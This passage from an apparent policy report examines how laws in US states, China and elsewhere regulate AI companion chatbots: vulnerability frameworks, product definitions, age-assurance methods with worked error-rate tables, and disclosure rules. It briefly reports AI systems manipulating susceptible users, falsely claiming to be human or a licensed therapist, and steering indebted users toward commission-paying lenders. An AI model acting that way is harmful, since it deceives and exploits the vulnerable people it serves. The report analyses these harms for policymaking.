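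There seems to be little reason for a legislature to limit a duty to children when it takes nothing of value from anyone, as with a ban on AI agents posing as doctors. Most of the harms EPIC lists, including financial loss, delusions and emotional dependence, also affect adults. If the duty covers everyone, adults are protected without having to prove their age or disclose a diagnosis.

Liability, though, pays people only after an injury, and only if they can show that the chatbot caused it, which is difficult even for researchers with medical records. A restriction strict enough for a 12-year-old, meanwhile, would insult most adults. California uses this to pressure operators to determine their users' ages. Under Adam's Law, as Eichen and Leong explain, an operator that doesn't do so must give all its users the protections meant for children.

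### Rules for situations

Xu and colleagues base their alternative on an idea from medical ethics. In 2009 the philosopher Florencia Luna argued that ethicists should think of vulnerability as "layers, not labels". A label describes the whole person as vulnerable, whereas a layer describes one way in which something could hurt her under certain conditions, and it can be removed. For example, a woman who is recovering from surgery and has credit card debt may follow the news as shrewdly as ever, but be easily persuaded to take out a loan while she is on strong painkillers. She loses one layer of vulnerability when she stops taking the painkillers and another when she pays off the debt.

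The philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes with being human, since everyone can fall ill and sometimes depends on others. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty, bereavement or isolation. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from a response that was meant to help, as when a chatbot designed to relieve loneliness displaces friendships that would have relieved it. Safeguards can also cause it, as when Replika's 2023 update hurt users who were already attached.

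Xu and colleagues derive from this the idea of a "vulnerability situation", which combines the user's condition, the content of the conversation, how the relationship is developing and the product's design. A widower who asks for a soup recipe is in no particular danger, but he may be in danger if he asks an AI companion that calls him darling, at three in the morning, whether anyone else will ever understand him. They describe five such situations, which can overlap.

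| Situation | What is at stake | How a caring reply can do harm | What the reply should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bodily safety, in an emergency or a long illness | Comfort delays the call for help | In an emergency, break off and direct the user to help; in a long illness, give practical support without treating every chat as a crisis |
| Emotional | The ability to manage strong feelings | It intensifies distress, or feeds a need for constant reassurance | Acknowledge the feeling, keep a steady tone and limit reassurance |
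| Cognitive | The ability to form sound beliefs | The user takes agreement as evidence for a false belief | Put accuracy first, and accept the feeling without endorsing the belief |
| Autonomy | The user's ownership of a decision | It steers the user, or gradually takes over the deciding | Show the alternatives and support the user's own reasoning |
| Relational | Attachment, and ties to other people | The user comes to prefer the agent to people | Claim no special bond, encourage other contacts and make leaving easy |

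Under their proposal, an agent would use cues to work out which situations were present, adjust its replies and revise its view as things changed. It would infer only what it needed. For example, it can avoid agreeing that a man's neighbours are spying on him without deciding whether he has psychosis. Users could dispute the agent's judgement, and it would keep no lasting record of that judgement. It would try gentle, reversible responses before drastic ones.

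Two of these requirements are hard to meet together. Xu and colleagues point out that growing attachment shows only across many conversations, yet they want each assessment to expire with the situation. An operator could keep the conversations and discard the assessments, but its software would then have to reread a person's intimate history repeatedly. New York has made this harder when the user is a minor. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text of S9051B, a companion has an unsafe feature if it uses health or personal information from a previous session or from more than twelve hours ago. Read literally, that would include software that connected a girl's remark on Monday about not eating with another on Thursday.

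A bigger problem is that nobody has shown that the approach works. Xu and colleagues report no test of it, and they acknowledge that it requires more than current systems can reliably do. Software that could recognise vulnerable moments could also be used to exploit them, as the model that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained did when it manipulated susceptible users. A law that required operators to recognise these moments would have to forbid them to use that knowledge to increase sales or engagement.

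Draft rules in Colorado take a small step in this direction. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require notices that people can understand, "considering the vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of whoever receives them. The draft gives plain language without jargon as an example. An operator can meet this requirement by writing plainly for everybody. That is probably the best reading of the rule, because otherwise operators would have to investigate each user before showing a notice.

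### How far the objections to lists go

Xu and colleagues argue that a list of vulnerable groups can never be complete. A list that starts with minors, older adults and psychiatric patients could reasonably be extended to bereaved people, carers, refugees and survivors of violence. Many people also belong to several groups. When the rules for those groups conflict, an operator can apply the strictest rule, which places more restrictions on people with more problems, or the first rule that matches, which is arbitrary.

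This objection is good against a long list but weak against a short one. A statute that names only children doesn't imply that nobody else is vulnerable, just as a legal drinking age doesn't imply that adults can't become alcoholics. But such a statute does leave everyone else to depend on some other rule.

Users' circumstances may also change after they answer an operator's questions at registration. A man who is doing well when he registers may lose his job or receive a frightening diagnosis two months later. To keep a list of bereaved or indebted users up to date, an operator would have to keep collecting information about users' private lives. Age is easier to track because it changes on a known date.

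Stigma also depends on the group. All 15-year-olds are in the same category and will soon outgrow it, while older people will stay in theirs. Someone with schizophrenia may have spent years keeping the diagnosis from employers. If a retired judge's app starts showing her safety warnings after a certain birthday, she will understand that the operator considers her vulnerable because of her age, and she may well resent it.

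The paternalism objection is that classing someone as fragile gives an operator an excuse to override that person's own account of what they need. Xu and colleagues cite Levine and colleagues, who found a similar fault in research ethics, where special protection for listed groups restricts some people who don't need it while leaving out others who do. We accept a good deal of paternalism towards children, but for adults it needs a much better justification, and the more a rule takes away, the better that justification must be. China's rules on older users mostly add information and help, whereas a ban on companion chatbots for the over-70s would take conversation away from people who may have little of it.

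These objections don't rule out a group rule when membership is easy to check, changes predictably and carries little stigma. Being under 18 meets all three conditions, and few other categories do.

Xu and colleagues want to keep groups as a "prior", a reason to start with more protection and weigh certain risks more heavily, but not as a "gate", where membership alone settles the matter. The distinction works for older people, because an agent could begin cautiously with an 80-year-old and relax as it became clear that she was managing well. It fails for children, because if the main risk to a 14-year-old never appears in her conversations, nothing in them can justify relaxing the protection, and the prior works exactly like a gate. Xu and colleagues therefore concede more than they suggest, and their concession supports fixed rules for minors on the features that carry this hidden risk.

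### Three users

A 15-year-old boy uses a general assistant for chemistry homework and has started talking to it about a girl he likes. A rule for minors would protect him from the first evening, provided that the operator knows his age. Rules for every user would protect him from a fake therapist, but they would probably let him have a romantic companion because adults may have one. Software that looked for signs of vulnerability would find nothing wrong yet. If he began skipping meals a month later, the operator couldn't tell from his age, and only a response to what he said in the conversation would help. He therefore needs the rule for minors to cover risks that don't show in his conversations, and a situational rule to respond when signs of trouble appear.

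Xu and colleagues give the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has congestive heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. American companion laws offer her little protection as an older person. She would learn that she was talking to an AI system and get a referral if she mentioned suicide. China's Measures would add risk warnings. A universal rule like the People-First Bill would at least prevent the operator from using her conversations about the funeral to target ads at her.

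A situational response suits her best because her needs change from one evening to the next. On most evenings she wants company and perhaps help with a low-salt recipe, and an agent that kept sending her to a crisis line would be useless. If she stopped going to choir because the agent was easier company, it should encourage her to go back. If she said she could no longer breathe lying down, it should stop consoling her and tell her to get urgent medical help. A rule written for "older users" or "users with a chronic illness" would apply in the same way on all these evenings.

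The hardest case is a 40-year-old man who is becoming manic. He has slept three hours a night for a week, feels wonderful and plans to import electric boats. He wants the assistant to praise the plan, draft his resignation letter and find him a loan. No list of vulnerable groups includes him, and if this is his first episode, he has no diagnosis either. Xu and colleagues don't discuss mania, but of the situations they describe, the cognitive one is closest, because the assistant's agreement would strengthen a belief that needs testing. The resignation and the loan also put him in the autonomy situation.

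Long messages at four in the morning about a brilliant plan can come from any excited founder, so they don't prove that a user is manic. The user's right to dispute the agent's judgement is sensible in most cases, but it could defeat the protection here. People in a manic episode often don't recognise that they are ill, so a manic user would sincerely dispute the judgement.

The harm done by a false alarm therefore depends on what the agent does when it suspects mania. If it only argues against the loan, a healthy founder is briefly irritated. If it blocks the payment or calls his brother, the intrusion is serious. A universal rule could require agents to give honest criticism of any plan that involves quitting a job or borrowing heavily, which would provide the milder response without any need to detect mania. A man who has been manic before could also choose stricter settings while he is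 well. This would put him on a list of vulnerable users, but by his own choice.

These cases favour combining the approaches and choosing what triggers each measure according to how much it restricts users. Duties that barely burden users can cover everyone. Severe restrictions should depend on a fact that somebody can check, most obviously age. Cues in a conversation can justify mild, reversible steps, and perhaps stronger ones in an emergency, when delay would do more harm than a mistake. China already combines all three approaches. According to Latham & Watkins, its Measures ban emotional manipulation of any user, set special rules for minors and older people, and require reminders for anyone who shows signs of excessive dependence.

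### Four definitions of the product

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, defines it as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots that can recall earlier conversations.

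The act excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance and similar work. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion. Adam's Law adds exclusions for colleges that offer a chatbot solely for education and for employers that provide one to their own staff.

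A capability test is hard to evade by relabelling a product, because calling a virtual girlfriend a wellness coach doesn't change what it can do. But almost any good language model can meet a user's social needs if asked to, so the test covers more products as models improve.

Other laws use a different test, which is whether a product "simulates human conversation." Tobey and colleagues at DLA Piper (2026) find this wording in the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, and call it broader because it doesn't require a lasting relationship. Lawyers disagree about Connecticut. DLA Piper quotes the broad wording, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* and Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI law* (2026) both describe a definition much like California's, so the other four states are safer examples of the broader test.

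The wording in those states is narrower than it looks. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* covers a public service that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) has almost the same test, as did Nebraska's bill when introduced. The Iowa Legislature's *An Act establishing requirements and guidelines for conversational AI services* refers to a system's "primary purpose". The operator of a general assistant could argue that its product primarily answers questions or writes code and that conversation is just the means. If a court agreed, this wording would exclude an assistant that California's law covers.

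Idaho's law also has nine exclusions, and some are surprisingly broad. One exempts any product designed for "a narrow and discrete topic", which might include a chatbot that talks only about bereavement. Another exempts voice assistants on consumer devices, without California's condition that they must not sustain a relationship, so a 78-year-old who confides in a smart speaker may be outside the law. A third exempts features inside apps that are not themselves conversational AI services, which seems to include a companion character on a social network. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, adopted in May 2026, excluded such features only if they were not designed to simulate emotional companionship and were not part of a social media platform. The bill changed again before the governor signed it that month.

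New York's S9051B has the widest definition of the four. It covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" to users, even if the system has no human-like manner, social purpose or relationship with them. The only exemptions are for systems that businesses use internally and, if they can't respond on other topics, for customer service or product information bots and tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance. New York's first such law, from 2025, was much narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, that law's definition refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start unprompted exchanges.

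Such a broad definition is easier to justify because S9051B imposes relatively little on the products it covers. It prohibits a dozen unsafe features (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and operators may still offer them to users they have established are adults. The same definition would be oppressive if every product it covered needed audits and licences.

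China's Measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". Latham & Watkins list customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research as excluded because they don't involve such interaction. This definition comes closest to the harm that worries people about AI companions, but coverage can then depend on how a service behaves after launch. If thousands of people start confiding in a work assistant and it responds with affection, the operator has to decide whether the exclusion still applies. The Measures partly address this by requiring a safety assessment when an operator adds human-like features to an existing service.

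### Five products under each definition

The table applies the four definitions to five products, with Idaho's law as the example of the "simulates human conversation" wording. The entries are interpretations of the text, and a court might read it differently.

| Product | California | Idaho | New York (S9051B) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
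| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Unclear, because of "primarily" | Covered | Depends on whether it provides ongoing emotional interaction |
| Homework tutor | Covered if it can form a relationship with the pupil | Not covered if it keeps to a narrow topic | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Customer-service bot | Not covered if it does nothing else | Not covered if it does nothing else | Not covered if it can't respond on other topics | Not covered |
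| Shopping agent | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered, unless it can't respond on other topics | Not covered |
| Harm the wording can miss | Harm in one long session, without a lasting relationship | Attachment to a general assistant or a smart speaker | Steering by an agent that doesn't converse | Steering that doesn't involve emotion |
| Harmless tool it can catch | A friendly tutor with a good memory | A general chatbot with no memory or persona | An ordinary homework tutor | Few, if regulators apply the exclusions sensibly |

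All four sets of rules easily cover the romance app, but a law that covered only romance apps would miss many of the people at risk. The general assistant is therefore the better test, and California's and New York's laws handle it best. Operators in Idaho could argue that the state's law doesn't apply to a general assistant, and China's rules would cover one only if someone noticed how people were using it.

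New York's S9051B is so broad that it could make the homework tutor less useful. The bill has no exemption for education, so a tutor for a 15-year-old would escape only if it counted as research or technical assistance and could not discuss anything else. If a pupil mentioned his dyslexia in September, the tutor arguably could not use that fact in October to choose an easier layout, because it is personal information from an earlier session. The tutor might also have to avoid presenting itself as his teacher, since the bill's list of unsafe features includes output implying a professional relationship with the user. A legislature could exclude tutors, but the exclusion would need limits. In April 2026 the Colorado House exempted only narrow school tools that their makers had not designed to simulate companionship, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an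 Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026). Senators then removed the requirement that the tool be narrow.

New York's condition is useful for customer-service bots because it gives companies a reason to restrict what the bots can discuss. A bank can build its bot on a general model, and customers may discover that it will also talk about their divorces. In California, the bank could argue that it uses the bot only for customer service, whatever customers do with it. In New York, the bank loses the exemption if the bot is able to respond on other topics. But a restricted bot may be unable to help a customer who explains that she missed a payment because her husband died.

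The shopping agent is the hardest case because a law can cover it without controlling what it does. New York's definition probably includes it, but none of the dozen unsafe features concerns how an agent ranks products or who pays it for a sale, and once the operator has established which users are adults, the prohibition protects only minors. The Colorado House's April version explicitly excluded shopping, ordering and payment tools. A man with three overdue bills whose agent picks the lender that pays it the most commission would therefore get almost no protection from any of these laws. Widening the definition of a companion would not help him, because the danger comes from the agent's control over his choices and his money.

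## Establish a user's age without exposing everyone

Age is probably the easiest relevant fact about a user to check. But to find the children among its users, an operator has to check the adults too, and the more certain it wants to be, the more it has to learn about everyone. Age assurance means any method of establishing a person's age or age range, from identity documents to estimates based on a face or on behaviour. The law sets how thorough an operator must be, but what users have to disclose depends on the method used.

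### What an operator has to know

The weakest legal trigger is actual knowledge, under which an operator owes children special protection only once it knows that a particular user is a child. California's SB 243 works this way. A 13-year-old who never mentions her age gets no special protection, and the operator has an incentive not to ask. In comments on a California social media law, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the state should require only actual knowledge because age verification raises constitutional problems (CCIA, 2026).

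Most of the twelve state companion laws go further, according to Tobey and colleagues, and protect a minor when the operator knows or has reason to know the user's age. A girl who keeps complaining about her ninth-grade maths teacher has arguably given the operator reason to know hers. The operator can't ignore such remarks, but it doesn't have to search for minors among users who make none.

Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages. Georgia requires this only when an estimate is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that can generate sexually explicit material. Colorado requires operators to estimate every user's age by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. But according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the act's protections for minors apply to users whom the operator knows to be minors. An operator could therefore get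 an unclear estimate without changing how it treats the user.

Draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law issued in August 2026 would close most of this gap. An operator could not conclude from an inconclusive result that someone is an adult. The department would consider unanswered complaints from parents, recurring talk of high school, and sign-up forms that automatically fill in an adult birth date when judging whether an operator had wilfully ignored a user's age. It revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would appear only shortly before they take effect on 1 January 2027.

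Adam's Law is the strictest, because an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must treat them all as children. It must keep the settings that only a parent could otherwise change until it has actual knowledge that a user is not a child, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Under SB 243, by contrast, an operator that knew nothing about a user was free of the extra duties. A company that bans children must still check ages and publicly describe how it does so.

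China's Measures forbid virtual partners for minors, so operators there also need to know which users are minors. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft would have required operators to identify suspected minors, switch them to a special mode and let them appeal. Chinese phone companies register each number to a named person, which helps operators check age, but a boy who signs up with his grandfather's number may be mistaken for an adult.

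Britain, Australia and the EU have mostly tied age checks to harmful content. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires "highly effective" age assurance from services that publish or allow pornography, and the communications regulator Ofcom has said that this can include chatbots that generate it. As passed, the Act did not cover purely private chats with a companion chatbot that neither searched the web nor produced pornography. Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 aim to stop companion chatbots from giving children sexual or self-harm material, with age checks for the riskier services.

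The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, but it sets no general duty to find out how old users are. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but this duty doesn't oblige them to process extra personal data to work out who is a minor. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user may not count as an online platform.

### Whether New York set two conflicting standards

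New York's S9051B defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator has actual knowledge is a minor, yet it also requires operators to check ages using approved methods. The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, opposed an earlier version of the bill partly for this reason. It argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the two standards conflict, because the duties to children depend on knowledge while every user, including adults, has to go through an age check. Both provisions remain in the text that the governor signed.

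A duty to check users' ages is compatible with a knowledge standard, because the standard deals with children whom the check has missed. Under the New York State Senate's text, an operator may offer the features that the law calls unsafe only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. Suppose a 14-year-old opens an account. An operator that offers her the features without checking her age breaks the law, even if it knows nothing about her. If it runs a proper check that wrongly identifies her as an adult, it complies with the law until it learns her real age, perhaps from her mother, and then it has to withdraw the features.

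The drafting is still awkward, because the check has to show that a user is not a covered minor, and by definition nobody is a covered minor until the operator knows their age. A lawyer could argue that after an inconclusive check the operator still doesn't know the user's age, so the user is not a covered minor. But another clause refers to a determination of the user's "minor or adult status", which suggests that the check must establish whether the user is actually a minor. A court would probably prefer that reading, because the lawyer's would make the check pointless. The attorney general could settle the question with regulations that address inconclusive results, as Colorado's draft does.

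The Council's argument about the burden is stronger. The unsafe features include flattery and the use of personal facts from an earlier session, so an adult who wants an ordinary assistant with a memory will probably have to show that she is an adult. An operator can avoid the checks only by removing those features for everybody, which is much the same choice operators face in California. The Council also cited SB 243 as a model of the knowledge standard, but Adam's Law has since repealed the provisions the Council praised.

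New York does limit how much privacy users lose in an age check. Unless the attorney general's regulations provide otherwise, an operator must offer more than one method, including one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It can take a user's word that they are a child, but not that they are an adult. Immediately after the attempt, it must delete the information it collected, unless another law requires it to keep it, and it can't use that information for anything else. Deletion makes a leak less harmful, but it also means that a 19-year-old whom the software took for 16 will have to appeal with new evidence, because nobody can re-examine the original.

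### Asking for a birth date or a passport

Self-declaration means asking users to enter a date of birth or tick a box. It reveals almost nothing about the user, but a child can defeat it by typing a different year. Ofcom reported in 2022 that about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult age on it. Under both Colorado's draft and New York's law, a user's claim to be an adult is not sufficient by itself. A claim to be a child is more useful, because few adults have a reason to make one.

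To prove their age with an identity document, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a live picture or video of their face. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, reads the birth date and compares the two faces. The birth date is exact, so errors come from other sources, such as forged cards, blurred photographs and older brothers who complete the check for the user. No single error rate covers all of these, because the rate depends on how hard people try to cheat.

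Identity documents also expose the most information. An operator that only needs to know whether a user is over 18 receives a name, a face, a document number and often an address. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had photographs of their identity documents exposed in a breach at an outside supplier. The supplier had been using the photographs to review appeals from users after a system doubted that they were old enough. Colorado's draft would not let an operator make government identification the only way to prove age, which would also help adults who have none.

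### Estimating age from a face or from behaviour

Facial age estimation uses a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. The user takes a selfie, and the model estimates their age without needing to identify them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such systems in 2024. On one large set of visa photographs, the best system was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best system in 2014. Errors were nearly always larger for women's faces than for men's.

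An average error of three years is impressive for a guess from a photograph, but too large to reliably separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. Operators can add a margin, for example by clearing only people who look at least 25. Fewer children then get through, but most students will need another way to prove their age. The method also collects an image of the user's face, even if the operator deletes it at once, and a picture of someone else can fool the software unless it tests for a live person. In July 2025, some British users reportedly passed Discord's face check by showing it a character from the video game Death Stranding.

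Prediction from behaviour doesn't require users to submit anything. A model estimates the probability that each account belongs to a minor, and the operator applies the children's settings to accounts above a cut-off it chooses. Colorado's draft lists possible evidence, including payment methods, device settings, earlier interactions and context from conversations. A related method on the state's list examines the digital footprint of a verified email address. For example, an address used for years to pay an electricity bill probably doesn't belong to a child.

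These methods avoid document checks by monitoring users. Colorado's draft directs operators to collect only the data necessary for age assurance, but also to keep revising their estimates as new signals appear, including in conversations. An operator can do both by extracting a few age signals and discarding the rest, but its software still has to read what people write. The signals are also ambiguous. A teacher who spends every evening on eighth-grade algebra may look like a pupil, and a 15-year-old who asks about mortgages for a school project may look like an adult. Children who learn which signals the system uses can also avoid giving them.

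In January 2026, OpenAI began widely using behaviour to predict the ages of ChatGPT users. Its model uses how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they have stated. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies its settings for under-18s, which an adult can remove by verifying their age with an outside company.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, a service with 1.2 million minors would give about 144,000 of them adult settings. OpenAI may have improved the system since. Judging it also requires the share of adults it wrongly restricts, because a system that treated every user as a child would miss no minors.

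### Signals from devices and cryptographic proofs

California is relying mainly on a signal that operating systems and app stores will send to apps from 2027, which places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 or over. The signal doesn't identify the child, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) explains. A chatbot's developer must request the signal when someone downloads and opens the app. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1043*, which created the system, a developer that receives the signal is treated as actually knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. The developer also can't ignore its own clear and convincing evidence that the signal is wrong.

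The operator receives an age bracket instead of a birth date or a face, so users give up little privacy. But the signal is only as accurate as what someone entered when setting up the device. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* contrasts this approach with laws in Utah and Texas, which require app stores to verify ages. If a mother gives her son her old phone without changing the account, the signal will identify him as an adult. On a shared family tablet, the signal describes whoever set it up. Nobody can know the error rate before the system is in use.

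The signal may also be missing when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser. According to Eichen and Leong, operators must then meet the standard in SB 976, California's 2024 social media law, by reasonably determining that the user is not a minor. The California Department of Justice's proposed regulations would accept facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods, but not self-declaration. They would also require an appeals process. Once an operator found that a user was a minor, it would have to apply that finding at every point of access, so a boy whom the app classed as 15 would also be treated as a minor on the website.

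Cryptographic proofs offer the best privacy of these methods, at least in principle. A trusted body that already knows someone's birth date, such as a government office or a bank, puts a signed credential on her phone. When a chatbot asks whether she is at least 18, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that a valid credential contains an early enough birth date. The operator can check the proof without learning her birth date or anything else from it. The European Commission has developed an age-verification app intended to give users this kind of privacy.

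The mathematical check of a credential is almost never wrong, so errors come from the issuer or the person holding the phone. For example, an adult can unlock her phone and hand it to a child. People without identity documents or a recent phone may be unable to get a credential. The system also has to keep the issuer from learning where people use their credentials, or a government office could end up with a list of everyone who has opened a romance app.

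### What the errors mean for ten million users

Even small error rates affect many people when a service has millions of users. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 12%, or 1.2 million, are minors. A strict system correctly identifies 95% of the minors and 90% of the adults. A lenient one correctly identifies 85% of the minors and 98% of the adults. Both could be the same software with different cut-offs.

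| | Strict system | Lenient system |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 1,140,000 | 1,020,000 |
| Minors missed | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 880,000 | 176,000 |
| Total flagged | 2,020,000 | 1,196,000 |
| Adults as a share of those flagged | 44% | 15% |

The strict system catches 120,000 more minors and wrongly flags 704,000 more adults, or about six adults for each extra minor. If every wrongly flagged adult appeals with an identity document, the operator must handle 880,000 documents under the strict system, compared with 176,000 under the lenient one. If 5% of those adults have no suitable document, 44,000 stay on children's settings under the strict system and 8,800 under the lenient one.

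A face check could reduce the number of adults who need to show a document, but it would also wrongly clear some minors. Suppose everyone flagged takes one, and it clears 90% of the adults and 5% of the minors. Under the strict system, 88,000 adults would still need to show a document, and the check would wrongly clear 57,000 minors, nearly doubling the number missed to 117,000. Under the lenient system, 17,600 adults would need to show a document, and the number of minors missed would rise to 231,000. Real results would probably be worse for adults, because many adults who behave like teenagers online are 19 and also look like teenagers.

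The share of users who are minors matters as much as the software. If only 1% of the 10 million users were minors, as might be true of a tool for accountants, the strict system would flag 95,000 minors and 990,000 adults, so more than nine in ten of the people it restricted would be adults. A regulator that sets one accuracy target for every service will therefore get very different results from a homework helper and a tax assistant.

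An operator can also avoid many age checks by waiting until someone needs one. EPIC (2025), in comments on SB 976, argued that age assurance should happen only when a user tries to reach a regulated feature, and that the rules should put privacy ahead of accuracy. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged adults want a restricted feature, the strict system leads to 176,000 appeals, as many as the lenient system would if every adult it flagged appealed. The other adults can keep using the strict system under children's settings without submitting identification.

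This favours the strict system where a flag does an adult little harm, because most people can do without the restricted features and anyone flagged can appeal privately. It favours the lenient system where a flag would lock adults out altogether or force them to upload documents. EPIC's general preference for privacy over accuracy seems right for low-risk features, but it is harder to defend for a sexual role-play companion, where each child the system misses may come to serious harm.

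Courts may limit these choices in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in comments to California's attorney general that SB 976 unconstitutionally restricts every internet user's right to speak and read online (EFF, 2025). An adult who has to identify himself before asking about a sexual problem may well not ask. A federal appeals court upheld SB 976 but treated its age assurance requirements as outside the scope of the case, according to Biometric Update's *California seeks input on bill applying age assurance rules to social media*. A later ruling against those requirements would also cast doubt on Adam's Law, which applies them to people who use chatbots in a browser.

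### Vulnerable adults pass the check

A perfect age check would pass both the 78-year-old with heart failure and the 40-year-old who is becoming manic, giving them access to the features most likely to harm them. The highest bracket in California's device signal is 18 or over. Colorado's draft defines finer age categories, but the oldest is "over twenty-five", which groups retirees with 30-year-olds. Finer categories for older people would help little, since most 78-year-olds are managing well and mania can begin at almost any adult age.

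An operator in California that chose to treat everyone as a child would protect these two by accident. They would lose that protection once they proved they were adults, which might take only a minute.

An operator can't check for grief, debt or loneliness the way it checks for age, because they come and go and identity documents don't record them. For adults, an age check can add to the risk. A widow who uploads her passport to keep her AI companion's memory switched on has given the operator her verified name and age, which would be useful to anyone selling funeral plans. New York forbids that use of the data. A law that requires age checks without such a ban would make vulnerable adults easier to target.

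## Tell users what they are talking to and interrupt long use

An operator can tell all its users that they are talking to software, and suggest a break after a long session, without knowing anything about them and at almost no cost. Nearly all American chatbot bills would require one or the other, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Inspectors can easily check that a notice appears, but it is much less certain that the notice changes what anyone believes or does.

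### When an operator has to disclose

Some laws require a notice only where someone might be fooled. California's first chatbot law requires an operator to disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for systems that are obviously AI. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) points out that this exception could cover both ChatGPT, which is well known to be AI, and companions that users design themselves.

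The exception spares people pointless notices, but its standard is an ordinary adult. California's test is based on a reasonable person, so it doesn't account for a six-year-old who thinks that somebody is typing the replies. The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, partly address this problem. Under them, providers should consider age and disability when they intend a system for people who are vulnerable for either reason.

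Other laws require a notice whether or not anyone is likely to be fooled. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Utah's law on mental health chatbots requires one before the user can access the chatbot's features, and again if the user asks. A single notice may inform a new user, but that user may not remember it months later, and someone else who borrows the device will never have seen it.

New York requires the notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. From January 2027, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require the same for all users of companion chatbots, and an hourly notice for known minors. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide who might be misled. But people stop reading the notices, and ITIF expects them to end up like cookie banners, which most people click through.

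A short notice at the start of every session seems worth that small drawback, because it reaches new users, people borrowing someone else's device or account, and people who forget what they are talking to. The case for repeating the notice during a session is weaker and depends on whether repetition has any effect.

### Claims to be human or to hold a licence

Washington's law also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks. This probably protects users more than any label, because it applies when they are unsure what they are talking to. If a woman who has talked to "Daniel" for a month asks whether he is real and the chatbot says yes, a notice at the top of the screen won't do much good.

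An earlier draft, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, required operators to "prohibit and prevent" such claims. The final wording is more realistic, since no operator can guarantee what a language model will write. The law has no exception for fiction, which makes it awkward to apply when a user asks the chatbot to play a human detective. A sensible operator would let the detective be human in the story but have the chatbot answer truthfully when the user sincerely asks whether it is human.

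The rule covers whether a chatbot is human, but probably not whether it is conscious. A chatbot could tell a lonely man that it is a new kind of mind that woke up while talking to him, without claiming to be a person. According to the text in GovBuddy, Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, but only when the user is a child.

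A chatbot that falsely claims to be a therapist gives people a reason to follow bad advice. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the companion company Character.AI, alleging that a chatbot had presented itself as a licensed professional. New York's proposed S7263 would make companies liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate health or legal professionals, and two bills in Congress would forbid chatbots to imply that they hold a licence. Such a ban should cover implied as well as explicit claims, or an operator could offer a chatbot called "Dr Mara" that talks about its other patients without ever claiming to be licensed.

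Banning chatbots from doing a licensed professional's work deprives users of much more than banning them from claiming to be one. Illinois prohibits chatbots designed specifically to provide therapy, according to *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026). Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. ITIF objects to bans on giving medical, legal or financial information, and notes that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. It prefers Utah's approach, in which licensed therapists help to develop and review mental health chatbots. That approach seems right for tested products, but it doesn't help with a general assistant that starts acting as a therapist because a user began describing his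 divorce.

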